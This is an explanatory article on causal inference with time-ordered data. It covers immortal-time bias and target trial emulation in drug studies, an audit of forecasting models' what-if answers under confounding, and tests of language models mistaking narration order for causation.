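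Dates help an analyst decide what to adjust for, since a variable from before a treatment can't be an effect of it. But the rule "adjust only for what came earlier" has exceptions. Richardson and Rotnitzky mention a study of a workplace carcinogen that could not cause death within a year of exposure. Robins showed that the g-formula gave the right answer only when it used survival recorded after the second exposure. It gave the wrong answer with the earlier survival record, which an analyst going by the order of events would choose.

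### A common starting point

A response curve compares what happens with and without an intervention, so both cases need the same time zero. In a randomised trial, time zero is the moment of randomisation. In medical records, treated patients have an obvious starting date but untreated patients don't, and choosing a poor one can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

Suppose 1,000 patients receive a diagnosis and 10% of those still alive die each month, regardless of treatment. After one month, 300 of the 900 survivors start a useless drug. In the second month, 30 of these 300 die, as do 60 of the 600 who did not start it. The table shows deaths in the first month of follow-up for three choices of time zero. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* (Morita, Matsuura and colleagues, 2026) analyses these choices in general form.

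| Time zero for drug users | Time zero for non-users | Deaths among users | Deaths among non-users | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Diagnosis | 0 of 300 | 100 of 700 | 0 |
| Start of the drug | Diagnosis | 30 of 300 | 100 of 700 | 0.7 |
| Start of the drug | The same date | 30 of 300 | 60 of 600 | 1 |

In the first row, nobody in the drug group can die in the first month, because people who died then never started the drug. Epidemiologists call such a period immortal time. The second row leaves out the drug users' immortal month but still counts all the early deaths in the non-user group. Only the third row compares people who were alive on the same date, and it correctly shows no effect.

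The error can reverse the conclusion of a real study. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a reanalysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of an event in the two groups, was 0.56 in an analysis with immortal time, suggesting a large benefit. When the researchers copied the design of a randomised trial, the ratio was 1.12, which agreed with the trial's result. The paper also cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero.

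A different problem arises when a study starts following people some time after they began treatment. An observational study of hormone therapy found less heart disease among women who were already taking it, but a later randomised trial found that starting the therapy increased the risk. Women who had a heart attack soon after starting were less likely to be in the observational study's treated group, which made the therapy look safer than it was. Other researchers used the same observational data to compare women just starting the therapy with women who weren't, and found an increased risk similar to the trial's.

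The usual remedy is target trial emulation, which means describing the randomised trial one would have liked to run and then imitating it with the records. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) states the method's main rule: eligibility, treatment assignment and the start of follow-up must all refer to the same decision. If a person is eligible on several dates, each date can start a new trial with its own time zero.

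Some strategies look identical at time zero. On the day of a lung cancer diagnosis, for example, nobody can tell which patients will have surgery within six months. Hansford and colleagues describe a method in which analysts enter one copy of each patient under each strategy. They stop following a copy once the patient's treatment departs from that copy's strategy, and reweight the remaining copies to make up for those dropped. An early death then counts under both strategies, instead of only under "no surgery".

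Even this method's results depend on how finely the data divide time. *Partitioning Time in Target Trial Emulation* (2026) shows that the method can be biased when treatment comes before the outcome within a single interval, and proposes a correction.

Aligning time zero correctly does not remove confounding. Morita and colleagues studied about 148,000 Japanese patients on statins, some of whom later added a fibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats called triglycerides. When both groups were followed from the date they became eligible, the hazard ratio for heart attack and stroke was 0.83, so the fibrate seemed protective. Aligning time zero raised the ratio to 1.18, which made the fibrate seem harmful. Randomised trials of similar combinations found no significant change in risk, although they included only people with diabetes.

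The fibrate may have harmed these patients, but those who took it also had higher triglycerides to begin with, averaging 266 against 202, and were more likely to smoke. Adjusting for these and other recorded differences had already lowered the aligned estimate from 1.30 to 1.18. If doctors also responded to risks that nobody recorded, part of the remaining 0.18 may be confounding, which changing the dates cannot remove.

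## What-if questions put to forecasting models and language models

Some recent forecasting models, pretrained on large collections of time series, accept planned future values for a variable that the user controls, such as a price or a drug dose. A user can enter two plans and take the difference between the forecasts as the causal effect of switching plans.

### Why a forecaster answers with an association

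Suppose the airline whose prices and sales both rise during holidays runs its forecasting model on next month's ticket prices, then runs it again with those prices raised by 10%. The input doesn't show that a manager chose the higher prices, so the model may respond as it would to holiday prices and forecast higher sales.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, states the problem exactly. A forecaster trained to minimise squared error on observed data approaches E[Y | context, X = x], where the context is everything else it receives. If the user raises the planned X from x to x + δ, the forecast changes by

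E[Y | context, do(X = x + δ)] − E[Y | context, do(X = x)] + confounding term

The difference between the first two terms is the effect the user wants. The confounding term is zero if the variables the forecaster conditions on include no effects of X and block every back-door path, which is a path from X to Y that starts with an arrow into X. A calendar of coming holidays would do this for the airline if the user supplies it and the model uses it. Future visits to the airline's website would be unsuitable, because prices affect them and holding them fixed would block part of the effect. The result doesn't depend on the model's architecture, because it follows from the training objective.

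### The audit's simulated system

Bai tested four models. Chronos-2 comes from Amazon and TimesFM-2.5 from Google. TiRex-2 uses a recurrent network, and TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as regression on a table. Bai preregistered the audit, which means fixing the test conditions and the thresholds for judging the results before running any model. The simulated system has three variables:

- Zₜ = 0.6Zₜ₋₁ + noise
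- Xₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + αZₜ₋₁ + noise
- Yₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + βXₜ + γZₜ₋₁ + noise

Z is a common cause of the control X and the outcome Y. In the main test β is 1, so raising X by one unit immediately raises Y by one. The strengths α and γ range from 0 to 1.5. Each model receives 512 past steps and forecasts the next 64 under two plans for X. One plan sets X one standard deviation higher than the other.

Bai puts the same what-if question to a model after two kinds of history. Z affects X in a confounded history but not in a randomised one, where α is 0, as in an experiment. The confounding gap is the model's average estimate of the effect after confounded histories minus its average after randomised ones, measured at the first forecast step. The true effect is 1 in both cases, so a forecaster that estimates it correctly has a gap of 0.

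The models have one of three levels of access to the confounder:

- **Hidden:** they receive no values of Z.
- **Past only:** they receive Z up to the present.
- **Future supplied:** they also receive Z's future values, which are the same under both plans.

For comparison, Bai calculated the gap for a simple least-squares forecaster. If Z is hidden, the gap comes from omitted-variable bias. If the forecaster has Z's past, it estimates the weight of X correctly but infers Z's future from X. Suppose α and γ are both 1. In a confounded history, each extra unit of X goes with 0.43 extra units of Z, so for a planned one-unit rise in X, the forecaster predicts that Z will be 0.43 units higher and Y will be 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 units higher. After a randomised history it predicts a rise in Y of 1, so the gap is 0.43. If the forecaster is given Z's future, it doesn't have to infer it from X, and the gap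 is 0.

The past-only comparison is too lenient at the first step. In Bai's equations, the first future value of Y depends on the last recorded value of Z, so a forecaster with Z's past doesn't need to guess that value and could have a gap of 0. Bai acknowledges that guessing Z from X is a modelling choice. That guess becomes unavoidable only from the second step on.

### What the four models did

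For each combination of α and γ, Bai compared a model's gap with the least-squares gap. A slope of 1 means the model is exactly as confounded as the regression, and a slope of 0 would mean no confounding. The last two columns show the estimated effect after randomised histories, where the correct value is 1.

| Forecaster | Slope, Z hidden | Slope, past only | Share of gap left with Z's future | Estimate without Z's future | Estimate with Z's future |
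|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | Ignores Z's past | 89% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with covariates | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 1.32 | 1.32 |

All four models were at least as confounded as the regression, and three were more so. Those three show an association at the first step that should build up over several steps. Their gaps are close to those of a cruder regression that leaves out Y's previous value, with slopes between 0.94 and 1.17 when compared with that regression. Bai hadn't anticipated slopes above 1.4, so the preregistered rules didn't classify them.

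Giving the models Z's past made almost no difference. TiRex-2's average gap was 0.62 with or without it, and Chronos-2's was 0.73 with it and 0.77 without.

Supplying Z's future gave the models all the information they needed, but they still failed. Chronos-2 adjusted for Z only partly, while TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 barely adjusted at all. TiRex-2 responded less to X when given Z. Its estimate of X's effect after randomised histories fell from 0.97 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when Z's influence on Y was strongest.

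Bai also set β to 0, so that X had no effect on Y. When the histories were confounded and included Z's past, the forecasts still implied an effect of 0.47 for Chronos-2, 0.48 for TiRex-2 and 0.72 for TimesFM-2.5. With randomised histories, all the models' forecasts implied an effect of about 0. A company that had always adjusted a useless control in response to demand could therefore get a forecast in which the control appears to work. Lengthening the history from 512 to 2,048 steps didn't solve this, as Chronos-2's past-only gap was still 0.85.

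Accurate forecasts don't guarantee correct answers to what-if questions either. On 12,150 cases from a separate nonlinear benchmark, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 forecast more accurately than a regression that didn't adjust for confounding. But they got the direction of the effect right in only 68% and 67% of cases, compared with 77% for the regression.

The evidence is stronger for Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 than for the other two models, which Bai tested under fewer conditions and with a single random seed.

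### Missing information and unused information

A forecaster can fail because the data don't determine the effect or because it doesn't use data that do. Bai separated these explanations with pairs of systems that have the same distribution of X and Y but different effects. One such pair, with Z and the noise in X both having variance 1, is:

- X = Z + noise; Y = X + Z + noise with standard deviation 2.5
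- X = Z + noise; Y = 3Z + noise with standard deviation 1.5

In both systems, X has variance 2, Y has variance 11.25 and their covariance is 3. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 1 in the first system and does not change it in the second. If Z is hidden, no method can tell the systems apart, so a forecaster that gives the same answer for both makes no avoidable mistake. When Z's past and future values were supplied, least squares recovered the whole difference between the effects in such pairs, while Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%. The two models missed the rest because they did not fully use the available information.

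Bai then used linear probes to look for that information inside the networks. These probes are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a network's internal values. They distinguished randomised from confounded histories with 96% accuracy in Chronos-2 and 94% in TiRex-2. They also predicted the true effect, with an R² of 0.71 to 0.90.

Bai trained the probes on series with known effects, and ordinary regression statistics from the same series predicted those effects almost perfectly. The probes could therefore succeed if the networks only preserved information from their input, so the result doesn't show that the models computed the effect and then failed to use it. It does suggest that further training could teach the models to use that information.

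### Two physical systems

Bai repeated the test on a wind tunnel and on the light tunnel used in the structure-learning benchmarks. In the wind tunnel, X is the load on the intake fan, Z is the load on the exhaust fan and Y is the air pressure. In the light tunnel, X and Z are the currents to red and green lights and Y is a colour sensor. The experimenters set the controls using random walks, so the full data reveal the true effects. But over a short stretch, two random walks are often correlated by chance, which misleads a forecaster in the same way confounding does.

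The pretrained models instead underestimated the effect. In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2's estimates were 33% to 47% of the true effect and TiRex-2's were 18% to 22%. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2's were 56% to 84%. The estimates hardly varied with the chance correlation between X and Z, because the models responded too weakly to X in general.

A weak response can be an advantage. When only Z's past was available in the wind tunnel, the typical error was 11.3 for Chronos-2 and 34.8 for least squares, which followed the chance correlations. When Z's future was supplied, least squares had the lower error, 7.9 against 10.5 for Chronos-2.

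### Why a gap of zero is not enough

TimesFM-2.5 has a confounding gap of 0 without its covariate layer, because it does not use the plan for X. Its forecast is the same whether an airline raises prices by 10% or by 1,000%. A forecaster that always estimated an effect of 2 would also have no gap.

Bai therefore reports the error after randomised histories along with the gap. An attempt to retrain Chronos-2 with an input that marks interventions shows why both are needed. The gap fell by 55%, but mostly because the estimate after randomised histories rose from 0.75 to 1.13, overshooting the true value. The estimate after confounded histories only fell from 1.72 to 1.57.

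The gap can also be small because the data contain little confounding. This is why every model's gap was close to 0 on a public dataset about an electricity transformer. Passing both tests on simulated series shows only that a forecaster can handle series of that kind.

### What further training repaired, and what it cost

Bai continued training Chronos-2 with the ordinary forecasting objective on 3,000 simulated series in which X was random. The training took five to eight minutes on a laptop. In such series X carries no information about Z, so a forecaster becomes less accurate if it treats a rise in X as a sign of a rise in Z.

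The table shows three versions. "Replay" means mixing in artificial series like those used in the model's original training. In the last version, training changes only a small set of added weights. "Forecasting cost" is the rise in error on 200 ordinary hourly series.

| Further training | Gap reduction, past only | Gap reduction, future supplied | Forecasting cost, mean | Forecasting cost, median | Estimate when the true effect is 0 |
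|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.47 |
| All weights | 78% | 82% | 47% | 10% | 0.25 |
| All weights, with replay | 83% | 82% | 10% | 11% | 0.32 |
| Few weights, with replay | 54% | 63% | 1% | 2% | 0.41 |

On average over three training runs, the last version met the preregistered standard of reducing the gap by at least 50% while making forecasts at most 5% worse. But it was one of about twenty versions Bai tried, and it came after Bai corrected an error that had hidden much of the decline in forecasting performance.

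Meeting that standard also doesn't make the answers causal. When the histories were confounded, this version's estimate fell from 1.72 to 1.46, close to the 1.42 from least squares, while the true effect was 1. This version removed almost all of the excess over least squares, but not the bias that confounding causes in least squares itself.

Training all the weights helped more, but the benefit was much smaller when the true effect was negative. In the paired systems, Chronos-2 recovered 48% of the difference after this training, down from 75%. In the light tunnel, the retrained model's estimates were 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect. A user who noticed only that the model now responded strongly to plans might trust it too much.

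### Learning from simulated interventions from the start

Another approach is to train a network on interventions from the beginning. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) introduces CausalTimePrior, a program that generates random causal systems with 3 to 10 variables. For each system, it produces one time series without an intervention and another in which it sets a variable, shifts it or makes it follow a planned course. The training task is to predict a variable's value in the second series from the first series and a description of the intervention.

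Thumm and Chen trained a small network on 100,000 systems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. In one test case, two variables had a correlation of −0.49 but the first had no effect on the second. After an intervention on the first, the second was −0.056. The network predicted −0.050, while a standard linear time-series model fitted to the case predicted −0.992.

That case is atypical. The network beat the linear model on only 45% of the 157 test questions where the intervention had no effect. It got the direction of effects right 70% of the time, against 94% for the linear model, and its overall error was about the same as that of always predicting the mean.

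The simulated systems also have no hidden common causes that persist over time, so the network isn't trained on the problem that misled the forecasters in Bai's audit. So far, the work mainly contributes training data with known answers. In *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use simulated interventions to pretrain a structure-learning model, but they too assume causal sufficiency.

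### Word order and causal order

A language model is also a forecaster, trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Wu, Wu and colleagues argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) that this training gives no theoretical basis for identifying causes. A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of each word given all earlier words, whereas in a causal graph the probability of each variable depends only on its direct causes. In their example, rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully. A language model uses the word "rain" when predicting how people walk, although rain makes no further difference once the ground is known to be wet.

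The difference is real, but the argument proves less than its title suggests. Any joint distribution can be written as a product in any order, including one that a causal graph generated, so a word-by-word product doesn't rule out an underlying causal graph. Words are also distinct from the events they describe, and a text can state that rain wets the ground. The argument shows that models aren't guaranteed to make correct causal judgements, but only tests can show how often they do.

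In *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026) try to infer causal direction from a language model's probabilities. They take two sequences of events, such as alarms from two parts of a telephone network, and replace the events with random symbols so that their names give no hints. They then compare P(X) × P(Y | X) with P(Y) × P(X | Y) and choose the direction with the higher value. The two products are equal for exact probabilities from one joint distribution, so the method relies on differences in how well the model handles each order. They report better results than standard algorithms on several datasets. But they assume that one sequence directly causes the other, so the method would always infer a false causal link if a hidden fault set off both sets of alarms.

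In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) tested next-token training in an artificial world with known causes. The networks didn't learn to rely only on causally relevant tokens, whatever the order of causes and effects in the training text. A modified training method taught them to do this, and they then handled situations unlike their training data. Ordinary training didn't achieve that with any amount of data or size of model.

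### Tests of order of mention and order of events

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, trained Llama 2 models further on statements about fictional events, so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. The earlier event always came first in the sentence in one dataset ("event 1 preceded event 2") and second in another ("event 2 followed event 1"). The researchers then measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model ranked "event 1 causes event 2" above the alternatives.

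| Wording in training | Question mentions event 1 first | Question mentions event 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| "Event 1 preceded event 2" | 93% | 2% |
| "Event 2 followed event 1" | 0% | 100% |

The two training sentences mean the same thing, so the model had learned the order in which events were mentioned and nothing about causes. Using the other wording in even 10% of sentences greatly reduced the problem. The models then made a different mistake, inferring from "event 1 happened before event 2" that event 1 caused event 2. This mistake, the post hoc fallacy, was more common in the larger models, up to 70 billion parameters.

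The causal links in this test were real in the fictional world, so the models' conclusions were true, even though the sentences didn't justify them. When Joshi and colleagues added statements about which events did and didn't cause others, the models became less likely to infer causation from order alone.

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B short stories with explicit causal links. In one story, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser. The models did well when the events appeared in causal order and much worse when the story began with the final effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. Asking GPT-4o to write the causal graph and reading the answer from that graph largely removed the problem, but the benefit disappeared when the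 researchers gave the model both the graph and the story.

Similarity of meaning can also mislead language models. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025) asked 21 open models whether one true statement explained another. Llama 3.2 1B accepted only 12% of the correct explanations, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 85% of them but also 36% of the incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use similarity as a substitute for causation, but the evidence for this is thin. In Phi-4 14B, the pairs wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.571, compared with 0.547 for those correctly rejected, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

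Much stronger models have since replaced all the models covered by these results. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2026) compared language models' accuracy on pairs of events narrated in chronological order and in reverse order.

| Model | Chronological order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 44% | 28% |
| Gemini | 45% | 21% |
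| Qwen | 26% | 18% |

The effect of reversal was not statistically significant for any model after controlling for the distance between the two events in the text and for which answer was correct. The questions were also only about which event came first. The results therefore do not show whether current models still mistake the order of narration for causation.

*Put the World Back* (2026) argues that models should reason from timestamps instead of position in the text. Timestamps show how long after a supposed cause the effect appeared, and so whether a plausible mechanism could have produced it in that time. Checking the delay would rule out some false causes, but not a hidden common cause. In the two-river example, the dates were correct and the one-day delay between the rivers was physically plausible.

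Other work from 2026 on causal reasoning more broadly reports mixed results. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are good at short yes-or-no questions about causes but weaker when an event in a long text has several causes of different strengths. *CausalDS* (2026) tests models as data-science agents. In one set of results, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus each had 81%. Scores vary with the tasks, and Opus had a pass rate of 65% in another set.

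### What a passive learner can know

A language model learns from text that people wrote, without setting any variable itself. Some researchers conclude that it can only repeat the causal claims in that text. Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots" in 2023.

The opposing argument is that text contains the results of interventions. If a medical journal reports that researchers assigned a drug at random and 60% of treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of the others, a model that learns this sentence has learned the drug's effect. Xia and colleagues' proof that a network can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about interventions applies to networks trained only on observations, so it doesn't cover a model trained on experimental reports.

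*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) argues that passive learners can acquire general strategies for discovering causes, especially from text that explains what an observation shows. According to Joshi and colleagues, its experiments show that networks trained from scratch on passive data can apply such strategies to causal structures absent from that data.

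Bai's audit supports part of this argument. Chronos-2 never set X during its further training, but its answers to what-if questions improved after it learned from series in which X was random. The improvement depends on whether the records include interventions, not on whether the learner carried them out.

Knowing the results of past experiments is different from working out causes in a new case. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, tested whether language models could do the latter by describing correlations among variables and asking which causal conclusions followed. Seventeen models performed close to chance. Further training helped on questions similar to the training examples but not on unfamiliar ones. Joshi and colleagues found a related weakness when they trained Llama 2 7B on statements such as "if event 1 had not happened, event 2 would not have happened".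 The model chose the correct causal relation only 29% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing.

Text is also an uneven source of causal knowledge. As the 2026 survey points out, people often write that one thing led to another but seldom mention that two events had no connection. Text also mixes reports of randomised trials with confounded studies and common beliefs, and a model has to learn which deserve more weight. *RAudit* (2026) suggests that models often fail to do this. In one of the two most common kinds of failure it found, models supported a claim about an intervention with correlations or historical trends, sometimes even when the question described a randomised trial. In the other, they objected that "other factors" might explain a result without naming the confounder.

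The passive-learning argument is therefore strongest for questions already studied by experiment, such as whether an established drug works. It is much weaker for an airline that wants to know how a price rise would affect its sales, because there may be no published experiment on that market. A language model could suggest holidays as a confounder and write the code to adjust for them, but its answer could still be wrong if the airline's data left out another common cause.

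A model that can run experiments could avoid this limit for any variable it can set. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests whether language models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, can design and run useful experiments on their own.
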